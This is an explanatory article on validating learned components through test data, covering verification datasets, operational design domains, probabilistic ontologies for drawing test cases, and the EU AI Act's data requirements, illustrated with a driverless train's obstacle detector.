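# Validating AI-based systems through test data: verification datasets and out-of-domain tests

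## What does it mean to validate an AI-based system with test data?

Validating an AI-based system with test data means running the finished system on inputs selected for the test, comparing its outputs with the correct answers, and inferring how well it will work in use. Engineers test ordinary software in much the same way, but they can also read the program and reason about it. They can do little of this with a system that has learned its behaviour from examples, so most of the evidence must come from test data. The learned part, or *component*, is usually inside a larger system of conventional software and hardware. The *auditor* is whoever tests it independently of its developer, such as a certifier, a regulator's test body or a separate team in the same company.

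### Why one wrong answer is not a bug

A programmer writes the rules in a level crossing's control software by hand, for example that the barriers stay down while a train occupies the section. If the barriers rise too early in a test, an engineer can trace the error to the faulty line, correct it and check that the correction works.

The developer of a learned component trains it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The developer collects labelled examples, such as photographs with a note of what each one shows, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network until the network labels as many of the photographs as possible correctly. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, compares the trained network to a highly intricate regression model. Nobody knows what the individual parameters mean, so when the network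 mistakes a cat for a dog, the developer cannot trace the error to a faulty line of code.

Wiesbrock concludes from this that bug fixing in the usual sense is impossible. This is a strong claim, since a developer can add pictures like the failed one and train again, which may well remove the error. But retraining can change parameters throughout the network. The new version may fail on pictures that the old one got right, and the earlier test results apply only to the old version. The developer has no way to repair the fault locally, without affecting the network's behavior elsewhere.

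An auditor must also expect errors. Training aims for as many correct answers as possible, but some will still be wrong. Researchers keep finding inputs that a good network gets wrong; Wiesbrock cites a panda that a network labelled a gibbon. A user may accept such a mistake if it happens once in 10,000 cases, so a claim about a component's quality is a claim about its failure rate. In the simplest version, each test case ends in pass or fail, the component fails with some unknown probability *p*, and the developer claims that *p* ≤ *p*₀, where *p*₀ is the highest failure rate the customer will accept. A single failed case is compatible with every value of *p* above zero, so narrowing *p* down requires many well-chosen test cases.

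Wiesbrock uses a small calculation to show how much the mix of test data affects measured accuracy. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers each take 1,000 pictures. The first uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while the second uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both results are correct for the pictures used. The classifier is meant to work in Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats. A random sample of 1,000 pictures would therefore contain about 571 cats and 429 dogs, and the accuracy would be 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the results according to the true proportions. Because accuracy depends on the mix of inputs, a supplier's promise of 99.9% means very little unless the supplier states the mix.

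A single failure can still be a useful clue. A detector that misses one person in a yellow vest may miss most people in yellow vests, and the auditor can find out by testing it on more of them. The result is again a rate, but for a narrower set of conditions.

In *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) name two more differences from software testing. The data need testing too, because they shape the component. Some components can also keep adapting to new data, so their response to the same input changes over time, and a test result holds for the version that the auditor tested.

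### The vocabulary, on a driverless train

On most railways, a driver watches the line ahead. In the case Wiesbrock works through, a driverless train uses an obstacle detector instead. We can think of the detector as a set of cameras at the front of the train and a neural network that reports any person, vehicle or other object within the clearance gauge, the space close to the rails that must be free for the train to pass. Conventional software then decides whether to brake. The network is the component, and the cameras, braking logic and brakes are part of the rest of the system.

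No detector works everywhere, so its developer states a *domain*, which engineers call the operational design domain. Wiesbrock adopts a definition from automated driving that covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The table applies the main terms to an invented detector.

| Term | Meaning | For the detector |
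|---|---|---|
| Domain | the stated conditions and inputs for which the component should work | regional lines, day and night, rain and snow, visibility of at least 300 metres |
| Data description | a written or formal account of what the data must contain or do contain | a list that calls for persons, cars and fallen trees in every season |
| Development data | the data from which the developer trains the component | 200,000 labelled images from journeys on two lines |
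| Internal test data | data that the developer holds back to check the component during development | 20,000 further images from the same journeys |
| Verification dataset | data that someone assembles independently of development to judge the finished component | images from other lines, which the auditor commissioned and the developer has never seen |
| Out-of-domain input | an input that the stated domain excludes | a picture taken in dense fog, or through a lens covered in mud |

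The distinction between internal test data and a verification dataset matters because internal test data can share the biases of the training data. If the developer recorded on two lines in summer, the images held back for checking come from the same lines and season, and the detector can do very well on them but fail in the first snow. Wiesbrock makes the general point that a test method that relies on the quality of the training data is not independent of development and cannot expose a bias in those data. Safety guidance such as AMLAS, from the University of York, requires separate datasets for this reason.

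Out-of-domain inputs are easily confused with rare ones. A person lying between the rails on a snowy night is rare, but the domain in the table includes this case, so the detector must handle it. Dense fog may be common on some lines and still be outside the domain.

Data are *complete* if they cover every relevant part of the domain, and *representative* if situations occur in them as often as they do in the domain. A set with equal numbers of pictures taken in sun, rain and snow may be complete without being representative. A random sample from a year of journeys is roughly representative, but it may be incomplete because it will probably contain very few people on the track.

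### Two meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, validation data are a tool for developers. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, follows this usage. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines validation data as data used to evaluate a trained system and tune its learning process, and testing data as data used in an independent evaluation to confirm the system's expected performance before it goes on the market.

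Engineers use the word "validation" differently. Adel and colleagues define validation as checking that a system meets its user's requirements and solves the right problem, and verification as checking that its builders followed the specification. If a clinician requires a certain accuracy from a diagnostic tool, testing for that accuracy is validation. They make the same distinction for data, where validation checks whether a team has the right data and verification checks whether those data are correct.

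A "validation set" in the machine-learning sense belongs with the developer's internal test data. Validation in the engineering sense is the auditor's job, and the auditor does much of it with a verification dataset. The name makes sense because the dataset is used to check the detector against a written requirement, such as a maximum rate of missed persons within the stated domain. Judging whether the requirement and the domain suit the railway is part of validation.

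The AI Act's "testing data" do not correspond exactly to either kind of dataset. The definition requires an independent evaluation but does not specify who must be independent, and under the Act's rules for outside assessors, the developer holds the testing data and grants access to them. In most cases, testing data will therefore be internal test data.

### What the auditor does, and in which order

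An auditor first checks the descriptions, then tests the component inside its domain, and then tests it outside.

The auditor can check the descriptions without any images, by comparing the stated domain with the railway on which the detector will run, and the data description with the stated domain. This might reveal that the line has tunnels the domain statement omits, or that the domain includes snow but the data description doesn't call for any. Testing is unlikely to reveal such gaps, because a dataset assembled from a description without tunnels will contain no tunnels, and the detector can pass without being tested in one. The check comes first because errors in the descriptions carry over into every later step. However, even perfect descriptions are not evidence that the detector works.

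To estimate error rates, the auditor has to test inside the domain. With a complete and representative verification dataset, the auditor can estimate how often the detector misses a person and how often it reports an obstacle on a clear track, both overall and for separate conditions such as night or rain. Neither of the other tasks produces such rates. The rates are valid only for the domain, so if it excludes fog, even a perfect result doesn't show how the detector performs in fog.

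A detector in use will still meet conditions outside its domain, such as fog or a dirty lens. In out-of-domain tests, the auditor gives the detector inputs it was not built for and checks whether it *fails safely* rather than whether it gives the right answer. Failing safely means responding to an input it cannot handle by refusing, handing over control or moving to a harmless state, which for a train is usually a standstill. This response is often triggered by a *runtime monitor*, a mechanism that watches the component in use and flags inputs or outputs that should not be trusted. A detector with an excellent record inside its domain may report a clear track when its lens is covered in mud, and the auditor will only find this out by covering the lens. The results are harder to express as a single rate, because a rate needs a defined population of situations and there is no agreed population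 outside the domain.

ISO/IEC (2025) warns in the draft specification DTS 42119-3 that a system's environment can change after deployment until the inputs no longer match the training data. The draft gives the example of automated driving. Developers have tested automated vehicles on roads full of human drivers, but the traffic these vehicles must handle changes as they become more common.

### Who asks for such tests

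Some developers voluntarily order independent tests. According to Adel and colleagues, they do so when they lack the skills in-house, while in other cases regulation or the sensitivity of the application calls for a third party. These developers risk the privacy of their data and their reputation. Customers also have an interest in testing. In Wiesbrock's example of the cats and dogs, the customer commissions the two testers, and he suggests that a formal model of the domain could serve as the requirements document between customer and developer.

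The European Union's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its most demanding rules concern *high-risk* systems. These include AI safety components in certain products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification.

Article 10 of the AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and testing data sets to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for what the system is meant to do. As far as possible, they must have no gaps or mistakes that matter for this intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as that purpose requires. For an obstacle detector, this would presumably include the type of line and the climate. The provider, the Act's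 term for the company responsible for the system, must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to close them. This duty is close to the auditor's check of a data description.

The law thus requires both completeness and representativeness, though with qualifiers. The same paragraph of the law allows the data sets to have the required properties individually or in combination. Read literally, this would allow a testing set with far too many sunny days, provided that the training set compensated for them. Such a testing set is unsuitable for estimating a failure rate, because the tester computes the rate from the test cases alone and would have to correct for the extra sunny days.

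Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, which gives auditors a figure to check. Robustness may come from technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, and this is the article's closest provision to a requirement on out-of-domain behaviour. The article sets no threshold or number of test cases, which has led to the complaint that the Act lacks testable requirements.

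### What a notified body may test for itself

A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before they reach the market. Annex VII of the Act sets out one procedure in which such a body examines a high-risk system. According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, this procedure is obligatory for the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III when no relevant harmonised standards or common specifications are available.

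Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body examines the technical documentation and, where its task requires this, receives full access to the training, validation and testing data. It may ask the provider for further evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests". It can access the trained model and its parameters only upon a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. After issuing a certificate, it carries out periodic audits and may test the system again.

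An auditor can work under these rules by feeding in inputs and reading the outputs, which doesn't require access to the parameters. But the annex does not define an adequate test or require anyone to assemble fresh data. A notified body could rerun the provider's own testing data and learn little that the provider did not already know. The annex does require the provider to retrain a system that falls short because of its training data before applying again, which fits the fact that such a fault cannot be repaired locally.

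These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. The recitals cite delays in producing standards and establishing national authorities. The reform did not change the quality criteria in Article 10.

### Railways, aviation and the international standards

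Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to driverless trains, because railway vehicles come under Directive (EU) 2016/797, one of the laws in Section B of Annex I. According to the recitals of the European Union's Omnibus, these sectoral laws will eventually include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. A new Article 60a lets member states permit real-world tests to check such products against those articles, following a plan agreed with the authority. For now, anyone auditing an obstacle detector can treat Articles 10 and 15 as a preview of what railway law will contain.

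Aviation belongs to the same group and has begun to write its own rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rulemaking task, sets out a general framework in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, followed by adaptations for individual fields such as airworthiness and air traffic management. In November 2025, the agency opened a three-month consultation on the first part, a non-binding draft called Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that the notice covers data-driven systems and offers guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for the various aviation domains.

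International standards bodies have built on software testing. ISO/IEC (2025) published the technical specification TS 42119-2, which contains requirements and guidance for applying the established 29119 software testing series to AI systems. It takes a risk-based approach, in which testers select test practices and techniques according to the risks of the system, its development and its maintenance. Part 3 of the 42119 series, the draft with the warning about changing environments, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation as complements to testing. The ballot on it closed on 12 September 2025, and the draft went back to the committee in October.

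## How is the domain of use written down so that test cases can be drawn from it?

A statement such as "regional lines, day and night, rain and snow" sets the limits of a domain but doesn't give the proportions of each condition within it, and any measured failure rate depends on those proportions. One remedy is to describe in words how to collect samples from real operation. Another is to write a formal model of the domain, from which a computer draws the test cases.

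### A recipe for one random sample

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue that trust in a learned component must be based on a definition of the domain precise enough to draw random samples from it, minimum performance requirements derived from a risk analysis, and a statistical test of those requirements on independent random samples. They wrote this position paper while the European Union was negotiating the AI Act. Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells certificates based on the approach and so has a commercial interest in its adoption.

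The example of a knife whose intended purpose is cutting vegetables shows why the domain must be precise. Its makers trained it on some apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. The buyer finds that it fails on one variety of apple, squashes crooked cucumbers and hardly ever works outside the kitchen. A better description would start from a question: how likely is the knife to fail at cutting a vegetable while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe? This question defines a population of situations, so a tester can draw situations from it and count the failures. The same knife would probably have a different failure rate in a commercial kitchen or in a household in China.

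Nessler and colleagues call such a definition a *technical distribution*. In their view, nobody can write down a mathematical probability distribution over all the inputs of a realistic application. They ask instead for a description in words of how someone could, at least in theory, collect random samples one at a time so that the samples statistically cover the whole domain. The description must include technical details such as the resolution of a camera or the specification of an X-ray machine. It is clear enough if engineers who know the field but did not build the component all understand it the same way.

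The recipe for the obstacle detector might be to pick a random second from all those that passenger trains spent moving on German regional lines last year, and take the picture that a front camera of the specified model would have recorded at that second. Weather, light and type of line then enter the sample in their true proportions, even if nobody knows them. The recipe also settles borderline cases, such as pictures from station stops, which don't count because the train isn't moving.

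The minimum performance requirements come from the risk analysis. In conventional engineering, analysts usually take a part's failure probability as given and calculate the risk from it. For a learned component, Nessler and colleagues want analysts to start from the acceptable risk and derive the maximum failure rate. Suppose a railway accepts one collision with a person per 10 million kilometres, and its trains encounter a person on the track once every 100,000 kilometres. If every miss leads to a collision, the detector may miss at most one person in 100.

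A limit on the overall miss rate can hide large differences between groups. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that may miss at most one person in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. It misses people with light skin at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and people with dark skin at 2 × 10⁻⁸. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸ and the detector passes, although it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. The requirement must therefore apply to each group separately, and the description of the domain must include skin colour so that a tester can draw samples from each group.

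The auditor draws fresh test samples from the technical distribution after training ends. If any information about them reaches the developers earlier, the result is invalid.

### What the AI Act asks for instead

Nessler and colleagues complained that the draft Act required only a statement of the system's *intended purpose*, which in their view encourages careless engineering. They called the phrase "sufficiently representative" meaningless for a test set unless the set is a random sample drawn after training from a well-defined distribution. Article 10 of the draft didn't mention random sampling.

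Part of this complaint also applies to the final text. Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, an unofficial copy with the Act's definitions inserted, defines "intended purpose" to include the specific context and conditions of use. A provider who wrote only "cutting vegetables" would hardly satisfy this definition. Article 10(3), on the European Commission's page, also requires data sets to have "the appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, with regard to the people concerned. An auditor could read these provisions together as requiring a domain with stated proportions. But a provider could also list the conditions of use without any frequencies, and Article 10(3) doesn't require a random sample.

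The Act also kept its rules on training data, which Nessler and colleagues consider futile at best. They argue that a training algorithm does not give every example the same influence, so a representative training set does not guarantee a fair or reliable component. A developer may even have good reasons to make the set unrepresentative, for instance by including hundreds of staged pictures of people lying between the rails. In their view, only a test of the finished component can show whether it is good enough. Their argument about proof is convincing, but inspecting the training data is still useful, because an auditor who finds no pictures of snow learns that the detector is likely to fail in snow.

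Technical standards could supply the detail that the Act leaves out, but they had not done so by September 2025. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) reported that month that standardisation was still under way and that no detailed conformity assessment scheme existed. The white paper presents TÜV AUSTRIA's audit catalogue, which is built on the same three elements, and lists inadequate domain definitions among the common pitfalls its auditors have met. Late standards were one reason the European Union postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026.

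Aviation has come closer to a domain with stated proportions. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA, in its guidance, asks for two descriptions of the domain, one for the whole system and a more detailed one for the learned component. Where applicable, the developer must trace the parameters of the component's domain back to those of the system's. On a train, the system's domain might include "heavy rain", while the component's domain would state how much of the lens raindrops may cover.

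EASA does not prescribe a method for writing these descriptions. Werner and colleagues propose one that requires the component's domain to include the ranges and distributions of its operating parameters. They tried it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and obtained a more detailed domain than earlier descriptions of the same task, although more detail does not make the distributions correct. Two industry standards with a similar notion of the component's domain, ED-324 and ARP6983, were due to be first published in 2026.

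### From an ontology to cells

The formal route starts with an *ontology*, a list of the things that can occur in the domain, with their properties and relations. Suppose an ontology for the obstacle detector has only three properties: weather (clear, rainy or snowy), time of day (day or night) and what is on the track (nothing, a person or a vehicle). Every picture has one value for each property, so the ontology divides all pictures into 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 groups, or *cells*. One cell contains every picture of a person on the track on a snowy night.

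In mathematical terms, the cells are equivalence classes. Two situations are equivalent if they agree on every property in the ontology, and each situation belongs to exactly one class. This works only if the values of a property don't overlap and together cover all possibilities. A picture taken at dusk belongs to no class in the example until the modeller decides whether dusk counts as day or night. The modeller must also cut measured quantities such as visibility into intervals, for instance 300 to 500 metres, 500 to 1,000 metres, and more than 1,000 metres.

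A cell that a tester selects is an *abstract test case*. It specifies what the picture must show and leaves everything else open, such as the person's clothes. Someone still has to find, stage or render an actual picture. Testers of conventional car software know a similar procedure, the classification tree method, in which they divide each input into classes and combine the classes into test cases.

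A test set with the same number of pictures for each of the 18 cells would be complete with respect to the model but not representative. To make it representative, the tester also needs to know how common each cell is.

### Adding frequencies to the ontology

Wiesbrock proposes a *probabilistically extended ontology*, which is an ontology with a probability for each cell. The probability is how often situations of that kind occur in the domain. In his example with cats and dogs, three animals in seven are dogs. If a third of the dogs are black, the cell "black dog" has a probability of 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7.

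For a railway, nobody can look up the probability of every cell, so the modeller starts with the frequencies of single properties, called *marginal distributions*. Weather services publish how often it rains or snows. Wind speeds in Germany follow a Weibull distribution, a standard family of curves, so the modeller only has to enter its parameters and a computer calculates how often the wind falls in the "strong" range.

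The frequency of each property alone is not enough, because properties can depend on each other. Suppose the weather on our line is clear 70% of the time, rainy 20% and snowy 10%, and it is day 60% of the time and night 40%. If weather and light were independent, snowy nights would make up 10% × 40% = 4% of the total. But snow falls mainly in winter, when the nights are long. If records show that 60% of the snowy hours and 35% of the rainy hours are at night, snowy nights make up 6% of the total instead of 4%, and rainy nights 7% instead of 8%, although each property on its own is as frequent as before.

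| Weather | Day, if independent | Night, if independent | Day, with the dependency | Night, with the dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (70%) | 42% | 28% | 43% | 27% |
| Rain (20%) | 12% | 8% | 13% | 7% |
| Snow (10%) | 6% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

If one picture in 1,000 shows a person on the track, regardless of the weather and light, the cell for a person on a snowy night has a probability of 6% × 0.1% = 0.006%, or six pictures in 100,000.

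A *Bayesian network* can store dependencies of this kind for many properties at once. It is a diagram of choices connected by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to an earlier choice. Each choice has a table that gives the probabilities of its options for every outcome of the choices pointing to it. To sample a situation, a computer follows the arrows, for example by first choosing day or night and then choosing the weather using the probabilities for that light condition.

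Writing the tables by hand soon becomes unmanageable. If temperature has five classes and depends on four seasons and four times of day, its table has 80 entries, and splitting one temperature class means revising every table that involves it. Wiesbrock therefore asks the modeller only for the marginal distributions and a function that describes each dependency. Algorithms then complete this specification to form a Bayesian network.

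In a small example, half of all hours are day and half are night, while 60% are cold and 40% are warm. The modeller enters a function *F* that assigns "cold" to night and "warm" to day. This cannot hold exactly, because there are more cold hours than night hours. The algorithm finds joint probabilities that preserve both marginal distributions and depart from *F* as little as possible. In the result, 50% of all hours are cold night hours, 40% are warm daytime hours and 10% are cold daytime hours. The table in the network therefore gives a daytime hour a 10/50 = 20% chance of being cold.

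For numerical temperatures *T* and times *t*, the algorithm minimises the sum

∑ |*T* − *F*(*t*)| · *p*(*T*, *t*)

over all joint distributions *p* that have the stated marginal distributions. Each term multiplies the distance between a temperature and the one that the function predicts by the probability of that combination. This is an optimal transport problem, a well-studied type of problem about moving quantities from one distribution to another at the lowest cost, and standard tools can solve it.

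The solution can make the dependency between the two properties too sharp. In the small example, it leaves no warm nights. The modeller can add noise through a parameter *β*. A combination *d* classes away from the function's prediction receives a weight of exp(−*β* *d*²), and the algorithm rescales the probabilities until the marginal distributions are right again. A large *β* produces a sharp dependency, and the properties become independent as *β* approaches zero.

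The modeller can also enter strict rules. If it never snows in warm weather, the probability of snow is zero in the classes "warm" and "hot", and the algorithm moves all the snow to colder classes. An auditor can restrict the finished distribution to part of the domain, such as people on the track at night. The other properties then occur as often as they do in that part, so the auditor can test a separate requirement for each skin colour.

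### From a line category to a concrete track

Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a railway and begins with the track. The first choice is whether the line is urban, regional, freight or high-speed. In this example, an urban line has a probability of 0.1 and a freight line a probability of 0.4. The track consists of three to seven parts, with each number equally likely. Every part has a length class, a curvature class and a direction. Left and right are equally likely because trains run both ways.

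High-speed lines have long, nearly straight parts, while urban lines have short parts and tight curves. Line categories, lengths and curvatures all have a natural order, so the modeller can number the classes and declare a linear dependency, in which parts tend to be longer and straighter as the category number rises. The algorithm uses this information to compute a Bayesian network that leads from the category to the individual parts.

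The computer can now generate an abstract track, such as one with five parts, the first of which is short, curved and turns left. For each part, it then picks an exact length and curve radius at random from the intervals that the class names stand for, with all values in an interval equally likely. It joins the parts with clothoids, curves that tighten gradually, so that straights lead smoothly into bends. The result is a concrete track that a simulator can display, though it is flat because the model ignores gradients.

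With four length classes, four curvature classes and two directions, a part could take 32 forms, so there would be 32⁵, or more than 33 million, abstract tracks with five parts. Nobody has to list these tracks or write down their probabilities, because a computer can draw tracks using only the tables in the network.

The model also includes signals, crossing roads, stations, woods and weather. Signals and other objects have a position along the track, so the computer can place them once it has drawn the track. Finally, the model includes a moving train and two moving cars, but their motion is modelled crudely. Wiesbrock uses uniform distributions for the moving objects and ignores the dependencies between them, such as drivers slowing down as they approach a crossing. He leaves modelling pedestrians to the reader, so the demonstration omits the most important case for an obstacle detector.

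The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary model of this type to derive railway test cases and render them in simulators, as prototypes for testing an object detector. A detailed trial on a specific AI component was still to come in September 2026. There is good evidence that engineers can build such a model and sample from it, but the demonstration doesn't show that failure rates measured this way match failure rates in operation.

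### When to stop subdividing

The 18 cells do not distinguish a person standing on the track from one lying on it. A modeller could add posture, then clothing, then distance from the train, and would need a rule for when to stop. In conventional testing, the rule is to subdivide until any two test cases from a cell are equally suitable for detecting a given error. Wiesbrock adapts this *uniformity hypothesis* to learned components by saying that the modeller should subdivide until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same cell.

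Suppose one in ten people on the track is lying down and the rest are standing, and a detector misses 10% of those lying and 0.1% of those standing. Its true miss rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1.09%. A tester who uses only pictures of standing people will measure 0.1%, less than a tenth of the true rate. Splitting the cell by posture prevents this mistake, while splitting it by shoe colour would probably make no difference.

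Pictures sampled at random from real operation would have prevented the mistake even without the split, because people lying down would appear in them in the right proportion. The hypothesis matters most for staged or rendered pictures, whose makers have only the cell's definition to go by. It also justifies treating all lengths within an interval as equally likely when the computer turns an abstract track into a concrete one.

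The modeller has to judge failure rates before any test has measured them. A subdivision that suits one detector may also be too coarse for its next version. Finer cells require more frequencies and leave fewer test pictures for each cell. Wiesbrock admits that the refinement can hardly be done systematically with realistic resources. He recommends making the model as fine as possible because he considers any approximation of the population better than none. That claim is too strong, since a model with badly wrong frequencies can give a worse estimate than equal numbers of pictures in every cell.

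### Inferring the domain from recorded data

Building an ontology requires experts who know which conditions occur together. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead infer the domain from records of past operation. They point out that experts can often state the range of a single parameter, such as an aircraft's altitude, but find it almost impossible to define in advance how some parameters interact, for example where they depend on the weather.

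In their method, each recorded state is a point in a space with one axis per parameter. Around each point, the method places a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state *x*, the value *α*ᵢ(*x*) measures its closeness to the *i*-th recorded point, and a single formula combines the values for all *N* points:

*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) · (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) · … · (1 − *α*_N(*x*))

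If two records each contribute 0.5 to a state between them, the state's combined value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The state belongs to the domain if this value reaches a threshold. The bell around each record is wide where records are dense, so that it bridges small gaps, and narrow where the record is isolated. The method uses held-back records to set the threshold so that it limits the probability of wrongly excluding a new record of the same kind. If there are also examples of states outside the domain, the method shrinks nearby bells until the domain no longer includes those states.

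The resulting domain can have holes, which is useful when some combinations of altitude and speed are impossible or unsafe. Christensen and colleagues tested this by removing one region from aircraft collision avoidance data. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes around the remaining points, wrongly included 54.7% of the test points from the removed region. Their method included 4.2%, and 0.55% when they gave it points from that region as examples to exclude.

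They also applied the method to two collision-avoidance systems with known domains, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. More than 99% of the validation points that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But at a threshold intended to exclude at most 10% of new records, the method placed only 59% of the valid points inside the domain for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones. It missed more than 10% because the limit applies to new records of the same kind as the existing ones, which did not reach large parts of the domain.

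A railway that had recorded journeys only in summer would therefore get a domain without snow. If its trains had often run with mud on the lens, muddy lenses would be inside the domain, whether or not the detector still worked. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out valid conditions missing from the data and includes unsafe conditions found in the data. They want the method to support expert definitions rather than replace them, especially where there is little expert knowledge.

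The method also doesn't show how common each state is. It merges repeated records of the same state before it places the bells, so the number of repetitions doesn't affect the domain's shape. An auditor can use the result to check whether a state is inside the domain, but representative sampling still requires a recipe or a model with frequencies. The inferred domain is more useful for checking an ontology, because a frequently recorded state that fits no cell is a sign that the modeller has forgotten something.

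### Guessed frequencies and an open world

Wiesbrock argues that, although many of the frequencies in a probabilistically extended ontology may be guesses, the modeller mainly needs figures for single properties, which weather services, statistical offices and railway institutes can often supply. Anyone can check these figures against records and test the assumed dependencies, for example by measuring correlations. He also cites earlier experiments in which even rough models produced better results than test sets chosen without regard to frequency.

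This answer works well for the weather but less well for people on the track, since many of them cross unseen and are missing from the statistics. Still, the guess about them is explicit in the model, so an auditor can work out how much depends on it. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of people by day and 1% at night. If 40% of the people on the track are there at night, it misses 0.46% of people overall; if 60% are, it misses 0.64%. With a permitted maximum of 0.5%, the detector passes in the first case and fails in the second, so the auditor knows that the share of people there at night needs better evidence.

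The recipe of Nessler and colleagues needs no such guess, because samples from real operation contain each situation in its true proportion. However, rare cases are hard to collect this way. If a person on a snowy night appears in six pictures out of 100,000, an auditor who wants 1,000 such pictures must collect almost 17 million. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw critical situations more often, provided that they adapt the performance measure and justify this mathematically. For that, testers must know how common those situations are, so the recipe also needs some of the frequencies that the formal model contains.

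A more fundamental objection is that nobody can list everything that might happen on a railway. Wiesbrock concedes this, but answers that the domain draws a boundary within the open environment, and that testers of conventional systems face the same ambitious task of covering all essential scenarios. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, similarly argues that any system operating in an open environment needs a careful definition of its inputs, whether or not part of the system is learned. According to the paper, the difference with AI is the need to argue that a dataset is sufficient, for instance in its labels, class proportions and coverage.

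Conventional systems already had this problem, but it is worse for learned components. If a conventional program brakes whenever a laser scanner measures an object above a certain size, an engineer can use that rule to work out how the train will respond to an object that nobody thought of. The engineer can't do this with a neural network because it has no such rule to read.

In the 18-cell example, a fallen tree on the track belongs to no cell, because the cells cover only an empty track, a person on it or a vehicle on it. A computer that draws test cases from this model will never produce a fallen tree. The modeller could add the value "other object", but whoever makes the picture would still have to decide what the object is. Pictures from randomly chosen journeys would eventually include a fallen tree, and a tester who tried to assign that picture to a cell would find that none fits.

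## How is a data description checked for completeness before testing?

Engineers use "complete" in three senses. A description of the domain is complete if it includes every factor that affects the component. Data are complete if they contain every situation in the description. A dataset's documentation is complete if it contains an answer to every question on an agreed list, such as who took the pictures and when. Meeting one of these criteria does not guarantee meeting the others. For example, the obstacle detector's pictures may cover every situation in a description that omits low sun, or a fully documented dataset may contain no snowy nights. The auditor can look for all of these gaps before running the detector.

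### Does the description name every factor that matters?

The simplest method is to ask people who know the railway. A train driver may point out that the sun blinds the camera on winter mornings, and a maintenance engineer may mention brake dust on the lens. Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues explain in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (2021) how such knowledge can lead to test requirements. They call a learned component's domain its *target application scope*, meaning the context and conditions in which the component is considered applicable. Experts list the factors that affect input quality, such as rain or a dirty lens, and testers check whether the data contain these factors and their combinations. According to Jöckel and colleagues, teams often skip this step and just collect a sample that is meant to represent the scope.

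A list of headings can help reviewers think beyond the obvious conditions. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) proposed dimensions along which aviation engineers can record the parameters of a domain. This approach starts from the data, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually start from driving scenarios.

Hazard analysis works backwards from an accident. The analyst imagines that the train has hit a track worker because the detector missed him, and looks for possible causes of the miss. Perhaps he was crouching, or the lens misted over as the train left a cold tunnel. Each cause must appear in the data description, either as a condition the detector has to handle or as one the domain excludes.

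In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues derive a component's requirements from the safety requirements of the whole system. They want developers to argue explicitly that these requirements are complete for the stated operating conditions. In one of their examples, a component must identify medical conditions from scans obtained in UK hospitals. The hospitals use four models of MRI machine, so the data must include scans from all four. Listing the models replaces the vague phrase "UK hospitals" with something an auditor can check, although someone must update the list when a hospital buys a different model.

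Analysts can only list causes they can imagine, so the auditor should also compare the description with field records. One way is to take random pictures from ordinary journeys and try to assign each to a cell. If 3,000 pictures all fit, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such pictures would not fit.

This works better for missing values than for missing properties. A fallen tree, which is a missing value of "what is on the track", fits none of the 18 cells. But a picture with low sun fits the cell "clear, day, nothing on the track", so the auditor doesn't notice that the description omits the sun's height. Records of past failures are more useful for finding missing properties. Picardi and colleagues give the example of a system that previously failed with pedestrians pushing bicycles, which leads to a requirement that the training data contain enough pictures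 of such pedestrians.

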